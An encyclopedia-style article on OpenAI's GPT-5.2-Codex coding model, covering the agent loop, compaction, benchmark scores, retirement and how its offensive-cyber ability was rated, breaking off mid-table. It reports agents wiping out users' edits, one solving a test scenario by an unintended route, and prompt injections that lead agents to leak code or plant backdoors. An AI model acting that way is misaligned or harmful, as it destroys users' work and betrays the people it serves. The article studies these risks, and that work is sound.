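# GPT-5.2-Codex: OpenAI's December 2025 coding model and its access programme for cyber defenders

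## OpenAI's Codex models up to December 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, an AI model for coding, on 18 December 2025 and withdrew it in July 2026. It was a version of GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model that came out a week before it, and was tuned for agentic coding, in which a model works through a software task by itself, reading files, running commands, and testing and revising its code.

GPT‑5.2‑Codex drew attention as a coding tool, in a market where OpenAI was under pressure, and for its skill in computer security. In *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), OpenAI said the model had stronger cybersecurity capabilities than any it had released before. OpenAI also judged that the model fell short of "High", the level at which the company's risk policy requires special safeguards before release.

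### The product and the models

OpenAI first used the name Codex in 2021 for a model that turned plain language into code and powered the original GitHub Copilot, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025). In 2025 OpenAI reused the name for a coding agent, a program that lets a model act on a codebase. Codex CLI, which runs in the command line on the user's own machine, appeared in April. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) announced a cloud version on 16 May as a research preview. By September there was also an extension for code editors, and OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes a single product tied to the user's ChatGPT account, so a programmer could start a task in the terminal and continue it in the cloud.

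"Codex" by itself names the product. The models that run in it mostly have longer names, such as GPT-5-Codex. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes the division between product and model: the command-line program comes with instruction files written for particular models, including one for GPT-5.2-Codex, and sends its requests to whichever model is in use. General-purpose models can also run in Codex. A remark like "Codex found the bug" therefore doesn't identify the model used.

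### What happens in a session

In Bolin's worked example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the codebase. Codex puts this request at the end of a prompt that lists the tools the model may use, names the current folder and describes the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. The model can respond with either a message to the user or a tool call for Codex to run. Here it responds with a shell command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model.

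This cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools and writes a closing message. In the example, the model writes that the diagram is finished. When the user replies that it lacks a bike shed, a new round begins with the entire history in the prompt.

To fix a bug, the model goes through the same loop. It reads the source files, edits one of them and has Codex run the project's test suite. If a test fails, the model receives the error message as text and can revise its edit and try again. When OpenAI launched the product, it said cloud tasks typically took between 1 and 30 minutes. At the end, Codex points to the terminal logs and test outputs, and the user can accept the change, ask for another revision or open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. OpenAI told users to check all agent-written code by hand before using it.

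Every file and test result makes the prompt longer. The prompt and the model's output must both fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, which is counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Bolin points out that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single round and use up the window. OpenAI addressed this with compaction, which compresses the earlier part of a session so that the model can go on working.

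The sandbox is meant to limit the damage an agent can do. By default it blocks network access and confines edits to the project folder, though users can loosen both limits. In the command-line version it covers only Codex's own shell tool, so outside tools that the user connects need their own protections.

### From codex-1 to GPT-5.2

The cloud agent of May 2025 ran on codex-1, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI trained it on real coding tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and a reward signal strengthens the behaviour that worked. The aim was for it to write code in a human style, follow instructions closely, and run tests repeatedly until they passed. The model was new in being trained for the same loop of coding and testing that the product ran. At first the agent had no internet access during a task, but on 3 June users gained the option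 to switch it on.

GPT-5-Codex followed on 15 September 2025. The *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes it as a version of GPT-5 trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning. It differed from GPT-5 in how much effort it put into different requests. OpenAI compared the two models on requests from its own employees. In the 10% of exchanges where the models wrote least, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5. In the 10% where they wrote most, it spent about twice as long reasoning, editing and testing. OpenAI also trained it to review other people's code. In OpenAI's testing, its longest runs on large tasks lasted more than seven hours without human help.

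On 19 November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max replaced the short-lived GPT-5.1-Codex as the default model in Codex. It was OpenAI's first model trained to work across several context windows, through compaction, and its first trained to operate in Windows. OpenAI reported in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) that the model had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations.

When a user changed files while an earlier Codex model was working, the model was more likely to try something destructive, such as wiping out the user's edits. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports a score of 0.75 for avoiding destructive actions, up from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex.

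The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Building more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* that Google had released its Gemini 3 Pro model the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Gemini 3 Pro worried OpenAI enough that its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and delayed several projects to put more people and computing power into ChatGPT.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that it was a direct response to Google. She told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but that the model had been in development for many months. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) gives her account some support. It reports that, according to OpenAI executives, outside customers had already tested the model for several weeks, which would mean that OpenAI had finished it before the code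 red. Competition could still have influenced the release date.

Besides Google, OpenAI was competing with Anthropic, whose Claude models had become especially popular with companies for coding. By some figures, Anthropic's share of that business had overtaken OpenAI's. Willison later called November 2025 an inflection point for coding agents, citing Anthropic's Opus 4.5 alongside GPT-5.1 and its Codex version.

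OpenAI built GPT-5.2 for professional work in general, including spreadsheets and presentations as well as code. Its better handling of long texts was the relevant advance for long coding sessions. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports nearly perfect accuracy on one test of finding and telling apart similar requests scattered through a text of up to about 256,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 already worked in Codex, and OpenAI expected to release a version optimised for Codex "in the coming weeks", which it did one week later.

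### System cards, the Preparedness Framework and dual use

OpenAI publishes a system card with its major models to report the safety tests it ran and the safeguards it put in place. For a coding agent, these include tests of whether the model refuses to write malware and whether it ignores prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file that the agent reads. When a new model builds on an older one, OpenAI often writes an addendum to the older card. OpenAI (2025) covered codex-1 in an addendum to the card for o3 and o4-mini. The card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), extends a document that is itself an update to the GPT-5 card, so a reader who wants the full set of safeguards has to consult the earlier cards too.

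OpenAI writes these system cards about its own products and chooses most of the tests, but outside evaluators also contribute. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card includes work by the security firm Irregular and the research organisations METR and Apollo Research.

Part of each card applies the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they require. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023. The version in force when GPT-5.2-Codex appeared, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from April 2025. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Much ordinary cybercrime falls below that threshold, and OpenAI handles it through other policies.

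The framework tracks three domains:

- **Biological and chemical.** A model reaches High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.
- **Cybersecurity.** The High level concerns models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations.
- **AI self-improvement.** Here High means an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

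The Critical level, above High, covers capabilities that open up a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The company that wants to sell a model therefore also judges whether it has crossed a threshold, which is a reason to read the published test results along with the verdict.

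OpenAI treated GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex as High in the biological and chemical domain, and placed all three below High in cybersecurity.

Security is hard to police because the same skills serve defence and attack. Someone who wants to know whether a patch works has to try the attack it should stop. OpenAI gives the example of fuzzing, in which a tester feeds a program malformed inputs until it malfunctions. Defenders need the technique to find flaws before anyone exploits them, but attackers also need it to find flaws. A model that granted all such requests would therefore help criminals, but refusing them all would fail defenders.

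Shortly before the December release, Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at Privy, used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex CLI, along with other coding agents, to study a critical flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages. He first asked the model to identify the flaw from the patch, but this failed, as did a larger number of repeated prompts. He then led it through a standard security routine of setting up a test copy, thinking through the possible points of attack and fuzzing them. Within a week this uncovered previously unknown vulnerabilities, which he reported to the React team. The team published its findings on 11 December. OpenAI presents this as an example of faster defence, which it is, but much of the credit belongs to MacPherson, who knew what to try next. An attacker with his skills could have followed the same steps and not reported the vulnerabilities.

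In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card, OpenAI wrote that it expected "models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold in the near future". Its own test results supported this expectation. Scores on capture-the-flag challenges, where the solver has to find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025).

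In the same card, however, Irregular found the new model about equal to GPT-5 or slightly weaker at offensive tasks. The new model solved none of the six hard challenges, while GPT-5 had solved one. Irregular did not have time to make full use of compaction, which OpenAI considered a main cause of the gains, so its tests may have understated the model's abilities. OpenAI chose to plan as though each new model could reach High. It first treated a release as High with the successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, although it had no definitive evidence that even this model met the threshold.

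### The announcement of 18 December 2025

OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.2-Codex worked better over long sessions through compaction, handled large code changes such as refactors (restructuring code without changing what it does) and migrations better, and performed more reliably in Windows. It also claimed that the model read screenshots and diagrams more accurately and was more capable in cybersecurity. Paid ChatGPT users could use the model that same day everywhere Codex was available. Developers who wanted to build it into their own software had to wait for access through OpenAI's API, which the company promised "in the coming weeks". OpenAI also announced an invite-only pilot that would give vetted security professionals more permissive models, but using GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex did not require an invitation.

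## The coding model from its December 2025 release to its withdrawal in July 2026

OpenAI's main coding claim for GPT-5.2-Codex was that it could continue long jobs, such as refactors and migrations, without losing track when plans changed or an attempt failed. These jobs can produce far more text than a context window holds, so the claim depends heavily on compaction.

### Compaction

Codex counts the tokens in the prompt as a session grows. When the count passes a set limit, Codex sends the history to OpenAI's servers, which return a shorter list of items to replace it. The model then continues the task. OpenAI's *Compaction*, a guide for developers, uses a limit of 200,000 tokens in its sample code. The limit has to be lower than the size of the context window because the history must still fit when compaction begins.

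According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the developer forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the shorter list keeps the user's messages word for word. The model's replies, reasoning, tool calls and tool results go into one encrypted item, which the model can use but a developer can't read. Bolin describes an early version of Codex in which the user typed a command and the model wrote an ordinary, readable summary of the session.

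If Codex compacted at 250,000 tokens and each compaction cut the history to 50,000 (figures assumed for easy arithmetic), the first compaction would come after 250,000 tokens of work. Each later one would come after another 200,000, putting the ninth at 1.85 million. A session of 2 million tokens would therefore need nine compactions and end with 200,000 tokens in the context window.

After the ninth compaction, 50,000 tokens replace the first 1.85 million, so much of the detail is lost. The model can easily recover some of it by reopening the project's files, which are still on disk. But the output of a test from several hours earlier, or the reason for abandoning an approach, survives only if compaction preserved it or the model wrote it to a file. Without that information, the model may retry a fix that already failed.

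Because the item is encrypted, developers can't check what it has left out. For this reason, one contributor to the forum thread advised compacting only the oldest turns. In a single test, another contributor asked about information that remained only in the encrypted item and got a fully accurate answer.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max already used compaction. OpenAI credited compaction with some of GPT-5.2-Codex's gains on long security tests, but the coding scores don't separate its effect from that of other changes.

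### OpenAI's benchmark scores

OpenAI backed the coding claims with two public benchmarks. In Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro, a model receives a code repository and must write a patch that solves a realistic engineering task. The public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The benchmark follows the design of the original SWE-bench, which uses problems that developers have already solved on GitHub and checks patches with tests that fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix.

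OpenAI had previously relied on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that scores on it increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests an agent in a real command-line environment, with tasks such as compiling code, training a model and setting up a server. It has 89 tasks, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max coding model*.

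SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025) reported scores of 56.4% and 64% for the model on the day of its release. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) confirms both scores and lists them alongside those of the general-purpose GPT-5.2 and the next Codex model.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro (public) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
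|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | no score in OpenAI's announcement | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.6% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 56.4% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 56.8% | 77.3% |

GPT-5.2-Codex scores only slightly higher than GPT-5.2. Its lead on SWE-Bench Pro is 0.8 percentage points, or about six of 731 tasks. If those tasks were a random sample of such work, a score near 56% would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, more than twice the lead. Testing both models on the same tasks removes some of that noise, but a six-task lead is still weak evidence that one model is better. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 the lead is 1.8 points, or fewer than two tasks.

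The improvement over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is larger, at 5.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, or about five tasks. Much of it probably came from the new base model, since plain GPT-5.2 already scored 4.1 points above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had reported 50.8% for GPT-5.1 and 55.6% for GPT-5.2, a much bigger gain than coding-specific tuning added a week later. The score hardly moved after that, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* gives 57.7% for a model released in March 2026.

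Further coding tests in the system card had mixed results. GPT-5.2-Codex scored the same as GPT-5.2 when asked to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI employees, as checked by hidden tests. It outscored OpenAI's earlier models on a test of replicating AI research papers, but did worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on a set of 30 machine-learning competitions. OpenAI advertised improvements in refactors, migrations and work in Windows, but its announcement gives no separate figures for them.

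Benchmark scores also depend on the software around the model. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, reported that a later model, GPT-5.4, scored 54.7% in Codex's command-line program and 50.5% in a simpler agent that had only a terminal. The higher score was still three points below OpenAI's own figure, though CAIS's score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was higher than Anthropic's. Differences of three or four points are several times larger than GPT-5.2-Codex's lead over GPT-5.2.

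CAIS also found that agents with unrestricted terminal access could look up the existing fix in the project's history or download the corrected code. It hid the history and blocked access to GitHub before running its own tests.

### Independent tests in 2026

At least two groups of researchers tested GPT-5.2-Codex by name on long tasks, and their results point in different directions.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents maintain software over time. It groups changes from the histories of seven open-source projects in five programming languages into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of new functionality. An agent has to build these in an order that respects their dependencies, always in the same codebase, so a bug it introduces early can affect its later work. The score combines how much of the new functionality works with how well the agent avoids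 breaking what worked before.

GPT-5.2-Codex scored 13.46% and fully completed 4.78% of the milestones. The best score was Claude Opus 4.6's 38.03%, and no model fully completed more than 13.37% of the milestones, although the best models score above 80% on isolated tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex did poorly even for such a hard test, scoring less than half as much as GPT-5.3-Codex (28.88%). Deng and colleagues compared it with plain GPT-5.2 and concluded that tuning a model for coding did not necessarily help with long-horizon work. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement, which presented long-horizon work as one of the model's main strengths.

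The model did far better in *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test in which agents built 22 pieces of software from scratch by following official specifications. These included a ZIP decoder and a parser for the programming language C. Each task requires roughly 1,000 to 10,000 lines of core code, which the researchers estimate would take an experienced developer weeks or months. The agents had to write in MoonBit, a new programming language with little public code, so that they couldn't rely on remembered solutions.

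GPT-5.2-Codex, running in Codex's command-line program, solved 17 of the 22 tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 19, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15, and Claude Opus 4.5, released around the same time as GPT-5.2-Codex, solved 10. The two Codex models completed all the easy tasks, and most of their failures were on the hard ones. One successful run in the benchmark lasted 24.6 hours, which supports OpenAI's general claim that agents can do useful work for a day at a time. Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2-Codex spent a larger share of its actions understanding code than GPT-5.3-Codex did, and that GPT-5.3-Codex needed far fewer actions overall.

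The difference between the two results is probably due largely to the tasks. In *SWE-AGI* the agent begins with a detailed specification and a fixed interface. It sees about 10% of the tests and can submit its work repeatedly until the evaluator reports that the hidden tests pass. In *SWE-Milestone* it has to change a large existing system, and its earlier mistakes make later changes harder. GPT-5.2-Codex seems to have been good at long tasks with a fixed target and a clear signal of success, and much weaker at maintaining a system as it grew. The refactors and migrations that OpenAI advertised fall between the two. They involve existing code, but a project with a thorough test suite gives the agent a similar signal of success.

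Neither test settles how much the coding-specific training added. *SWE-AGI* did not include plain GPT-5.2, and neither group compared the model with and without compaction.

### Protecting the user's edits

An agent that works for hours is likely to be editing a project at the same time as a person, and its tools can delete work quickly. OpenAI points out that a casual request such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead to commands that permanently erase files or overwrite a project's history.

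A user might ask for a change to a login page and then, while the agent is working, rewrite one of the files by hand. The agent finds code that it did not write and that may conflict with its plan. The easiest way forward is to restore the file to its earlier state, which erases the user's edit.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.2-Codex, like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before it, with a simulated user and a reward for leaving that user's edits alone. It then measured how well each model avoided destructive actions, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

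- GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66.
- GPT-5.1-Codex scored 0.70.
- GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.75.
- GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.76.

The two newest models both had this training, so introducing it can't explain the last rise, from 0.75 to 0.76. The rise from 0.70 to 0.75 is better evidence, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max differed from GPT-5.1-Codex in other ways too, and OpenAI published no comparison of the same model with and without the training. The score had also risen by 0.04 one model earlier, before the training was introduced.

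If the score of 0.76 is the share of test cases that the model passed, the model failed about one in four. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or explain how closely they resemble ordinary use, so the score can't be used to estimate how often users lost work.

### The sandbox and network access

The sandbox doesn't solve this problem, because the user's edits are usually in the project folder, where the agent is allowed to write. It is meant to protect everything outside that folder and to keep the agent off the network.

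When Codex runs in the cloud, it works in an isolated container on OpenAI's servers and has no contact with the user's computer. On a user's machine, the sandbox relies on the operating system's security features, which differ between macOS and Linux. Windows users could choose between a native sandbox, which OpenAI had still labelled experimental a month earlier, and the Linux sandbox running inside Windows.

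These limits can get in the way, for example when a project needs a software package that the user forgot to install and the agent can't download it without a connection. Users of the cloud version can therefore switch on internet access for a project, either for a list of approved sites or for the whole internet. Users running the agent on their own machines can approve running a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside.

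With the network on, the agent may read a web page or a package's documentation that contains a prompt injection. OpenAI says a successful attack could make the agent leak the user's code, add a backdoor or delete files. Leaking code is much easier with a network connection, since the agent has somewhere to send it. OpenAI also warns of leaked passwords and access keys, and of the agent copying code whose licence restricts its use.

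OpenAI trained its Codex models to ignore injected instructions. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max got a perfect score when OpenAI tested this in coding tasks, but the test covered only certain kinds of attack, such as an instruction to print a particular word. The addendum for GPT-5.2-Codex mentions training against prompt injection but gives no score.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it recommended keeping Codex in its restricted mode. The GPT-5.2-Codex card advises users who need network access to allow only trusted sites and review the output carefully. Approving a command outside the sandbox deserves similar care, because it runs with full access.

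### API release, price and retirement

Developers got access to GPT-5.2-Codex through OpenAI's API on 14 January 2026, almost four weeks after paying ChatGPT users. GitHub added it to its coding assistant, Copilot, the same day. Individual subscribers could select it themselves, while business customers needed an administrator to enable it first. The code editors Cursor and Windsurf also offered it.

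The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.2 Codex to developers through the Responses API* gives the price as $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. Earlier GPT-5 Codex models cost $1.25 and $10, so both rates rose by 40%.

The new rates were the same as those of plain GPT-5.2. OpenAI had defended the higher price of GPT-5.2 by saying it needed fewer tokens to reach a given level of quality. To cancel out a 40% increase, a model has to use about 29% fewer tokens. Whether GPT-5.2-Codex saved that many would have depended on the job.

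GPT-5.2-Codex was OpenAI's newest Codex model for only seven weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February, three weeks after GPT-5.2-Codex reached the API. GPT-5.3-Codex was 25% faster for Codex users and scored 13.3 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so users had little reason to stay with the older model.

On 22 April, OpenAI told developers that it would shut down GPT-5.2-Codex and many other models, citing reliability and a simpler choice of models. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, several users objected to the number of models and the short notice. They mostly complained about older models and versions they had customised, not the Codex models.

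GitHub's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026) announced the removal of GPT-5.2-Codex from most of Copilot on 5 June and suggested GPT-5.3-Codex as the alternative. OpenAI's *Deprecations* confirms that the API shutdown followed on 23 July, as planned, after the model had been available there for just over six months. The general GPT-5.2 model stayed in the API longer, and a list that a forum member compiled in July included it among the models with no shutdown date.

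OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, as the replacement. *3DCodeEdit* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for editing 3D programs, lists that model's release date as 9 July, so developers who wanted to move straight to it had two weeks to test it and switch. As of December 2026, OpenAI's current models for coding are GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, a reference page for developers, now uses Astra in its compaction example.

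## How OpenAI judged the model's cybersecurity ability, December 2025 to February 2026

Eight days before OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported the company's warning that its upcoming models would probably reach the High level. OpenAI then placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High. Seven weeks later it treated the next Codex model as High, although the two models scored similarly on several tests.

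### What High means

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model counts as High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do this, for example, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm in either of these ways, and found that each had demanded three skills:

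- discovering advanced exploits that are useful in real operations
- automating an attack from start to finish in pursuit of a goal
- operating consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery

Requiring all three skills makes the definition stricter than the framework's wording suggests. The framework has an "or" between its two examples, so a model that only automated the discovery of serious vulnerabilities should qualify. But if that model were poor at running an operation, it would lack one of the three skills and would not qualify. The requirement could therefore understate the danger, because human attackers who already know how to run an operation may need a model only for the exploits.

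OpenAI also described High more loosely in its 10 December post on cyber resilience, where it included models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. It judged GPT-5.2-Codex by the stricter wording, which requires automation rather than just assistance.

### Professional capture-the-flag challenges

OpenAI used three tests to measure the three skills. For finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, it used publicly available CTF challenges that its in-house expert had rated professional level. They cover areas such as web applications, reverse engineering and cryptography, and each requires at least two linked steps. The model worked on a Linux machine with common security tools.

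OpenAI runs each challenge 16 times and reports pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. This is a generous measure, because a model that solves a challenge on one attempt in five has a pass@12 of 93%.

GPT-5.2-Codex had the best capture-the-flag (CTF) result of any OpenAI model up to then, which OpenAI attributed partly to compaction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the next model only matched it. But OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.3-Codex lists CTF scores of 77.6% for that model, 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 67.7% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI had earlier reported 76% for the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the announcement probably used different challenges or a different scoring rule, but OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy.

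OpenAI acknowledges that capture-the-flag challenges test isolated skills along prepared paths. They don't show whether a model can plan a campaign, deceive people or adapt when a defender responds.

### CVE-Bench

To test how consistently the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities, OpenAI used CVE-Bench, a public benchmark built from real vulnerabilities in open-source web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges because it had technical trouble with the other six. The model received a general description of its task, but not the source code or a description of the flaw.

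The score is pass@1, averaged over three attempts at each challenge, so it measures how often a single attempt succeeds. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%, or about 89 successes in 102 attempts across 34 challenges. VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI coding grows teeth* reported at launch that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a close second.

The benchmark covers only web applications, whose flaws OpenAI considers less useful to attackers than flaws in operating systems. The company's experts also regard the vulnerabilities in the test as relatively straightforward. A high score therefore shows that a model is consistent on fairly easy targets.

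### Cyber Range

Cyber Range is OpenAI's own test of whole operations. The model gets an abstract objective in an emulated network and has to make a plan, find the weaknesses it needs and combine them. In December there were 11 scenarios, two of them new:

- GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 9 (81.8%).
- GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 (72.7%).
- GPT-5.2 Thinking, the reasoning version of the general-purpose model, passed 7 (63.6%).

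GPT-5.2-Codex failed two scenarios that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had solved. It did better only on the Leaked Token scenario, which it solved by a route OpenAI had not intended. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also got through Leaked Token in November by exploiting an unintended misconfiguration, but OpenAI recorded that as a partial success. Under the same rule, GPT-5.2-Codex would have had 7 full passes, no more than GPT-5.2 Thinking.

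A model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 trials. If its chance of success in each trial is *p*, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing is 1 − (1 − *p*)^16.

| Chance of success in one trial | Chance of passing the scenario |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 20% | 97% |
| 90% | nearly 100% |

A model with a 5% chance of success in each trial will therefore pass more often than not, and it gets the same mark as a model that almost always succeeds. A fail is more informative, since a model with even a 20% chance of success would rarely fail all 16 trials. A difference of one scenario is also weak evidence that GPT-5.2-Codex was worse than its predecessor, because it may just have been less lucky on a scenario that both models rarely solved.

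OpenAI's emulated networks have no defenders or monitoring that might interrupt an attack. They also contain less clutter than a real network, which makes the right path easier to find.

### The claim of "significantly stronger" capabilities

In the launch announcement, OpenAI described the model's cybersecurity capabilities as "significantly stronger" and pointed to a chart of its CTF results, where it saw a third jump after those with GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The announcement doesn't mention OpenAI's other two tests, which give the claim little support. In the system card, OpenAI calls the improvement over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on CVE-Bench incremental, and the Cyber Range score went down.

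Irregular, the outside security firm that had also tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, found a much larger improvement. In November the older model had average success rates of 37% on simulated network attacks, 41% on vulnerability research and exploitation, and 43% on evading detection. In December GPT-5.2-Codex scored 79%, 80% and 49%, even though Irregular left out the easy challenges. But Irregular ran the December tests with compaction, which it had not been able to use fully a month earlier, so some of the gain may have come from better testing.

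### What Irregular found

Irregular gave GPT-5.2-Codex up to 1,000 turns per challenge at its highest reasoning setting and ran each challenge several times. A run counted as a success if the model retrieved a hidden flag.

It also calculated the cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded), which was $5.90 for vulnerability research, $17.90 for evasion and $32.80 for network attacks. At these prices, someone with a well-defined task could afford many failed attempts, as long as nobody noticed them.

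Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex concludes that the model could help moderately skilled operators, and could help experts with narrow subtasks. In one challenge, the model diagnosed a cryptographic flaw in a custom protocol and wrote a program that recovered the protected text. Irregular thought such skills could reduce bottlenecks in vulnerability research. The High definition uses similar language, but it requires a model to remove bottlenecks to scaling whole operations.

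The model did much worse when it had to combine its skills. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests multi-stage operations under realistic constraints, because benchmarks of isolated tasks miss much of what makes a real campaign difficult. GPT-5.2-Codex solved none of the benchmark's challenges. According to Irregular, the model had the individual techniques but could not reliably put them in order and adapt them over a long interaction.

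This is the best outside evidence that GPT-5.2-Codex could not automate whole operations, though Irregular cautioned that a different test set-up might have produced a higher score. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has likewise found that cyber tests underestimate models' abilities when they allow too few tokens.

Later results on the same benchmark show that a model can solve a challenge without doing so reliably. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking had solved 5 of the 11 challenges but had succeeded in only 11% of attempts on average. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of the 11, with an average success rate of 28%.

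### OpenAI's case for "not High"

OpenAI requires strong results on all three tests for a High rating, but doesn't treat them as sufficient because the tests leave out so much. Its Safety Advisory Group and leadership decided that GPT-5.2-Codex did not meet that requirement because the model was not consistent enough.

A good argument for caring about consistency is that the risk of failure compounds across steps. If an operation needs five steps in a row and a model completes each one 87% of the time, with one try per step, the operation succeeds only about half the time. Each failure also gives a defender another chance to notice the attack.

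The argument is weaker for attacks on large numbers of poorly defended websites, because a criminal who fails at one can move on to another. But OpenAI defines High partly in terms of hardened targets, and its framework addresses much greater harm than ordinary cybercrime.

Outsiders can't check the threshold for "potentially High" capability. OpenAI wrote that the CVE-Bench result fell below it, but did not publish a number for the threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't give one either and, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests.

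GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, and OpenAI reported that it was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three tests. If OpenAI applied the same CVE-Bench threshold to GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored 87%, that threshold must be above 87% and no higher than 90%. The two scores differ by about three successes over 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.2-Codex had probably already met the CTF threshold, since the two models tied on that test.

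Given the CyScenarioBench result, the decision looks reasonable as a judgment of whether the model could automate whole operations. OpenAI had less evidence about the model's ability to find serious vulnerabilities. Its CTFs use prepared challenges and CVE-Bench covers only web applications, so neither test shows whether the model could find new flaws in well-defended software. In November OpenAI had said it was working on more tests of this ability, and the Safety Advisory Group had recommended making the cyber tests harder. The December card still relied on the same three benchmarks.

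Irregular later built FrontierCyber, a benchmark that partly fills this gap by using current, off-the-shelf products with no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of its 197 challenges. GPT-5.2-Codex has no comparable result.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the burden of proof

Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, described the cybersecurity risks of GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as "unprecedented". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had High cybersecurity capability, but treated it as High as a precaution. The model had met all of OpenAI's "canary thresholds", warning levels past which the company could no longer rule out High capability.

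The February results show where the two Codex models differed. Irregular ran GPT-5.2-Codex again for this comparison, so the model's scores differ from its December scores.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional CTFs (OpenAI) | tied | tied |
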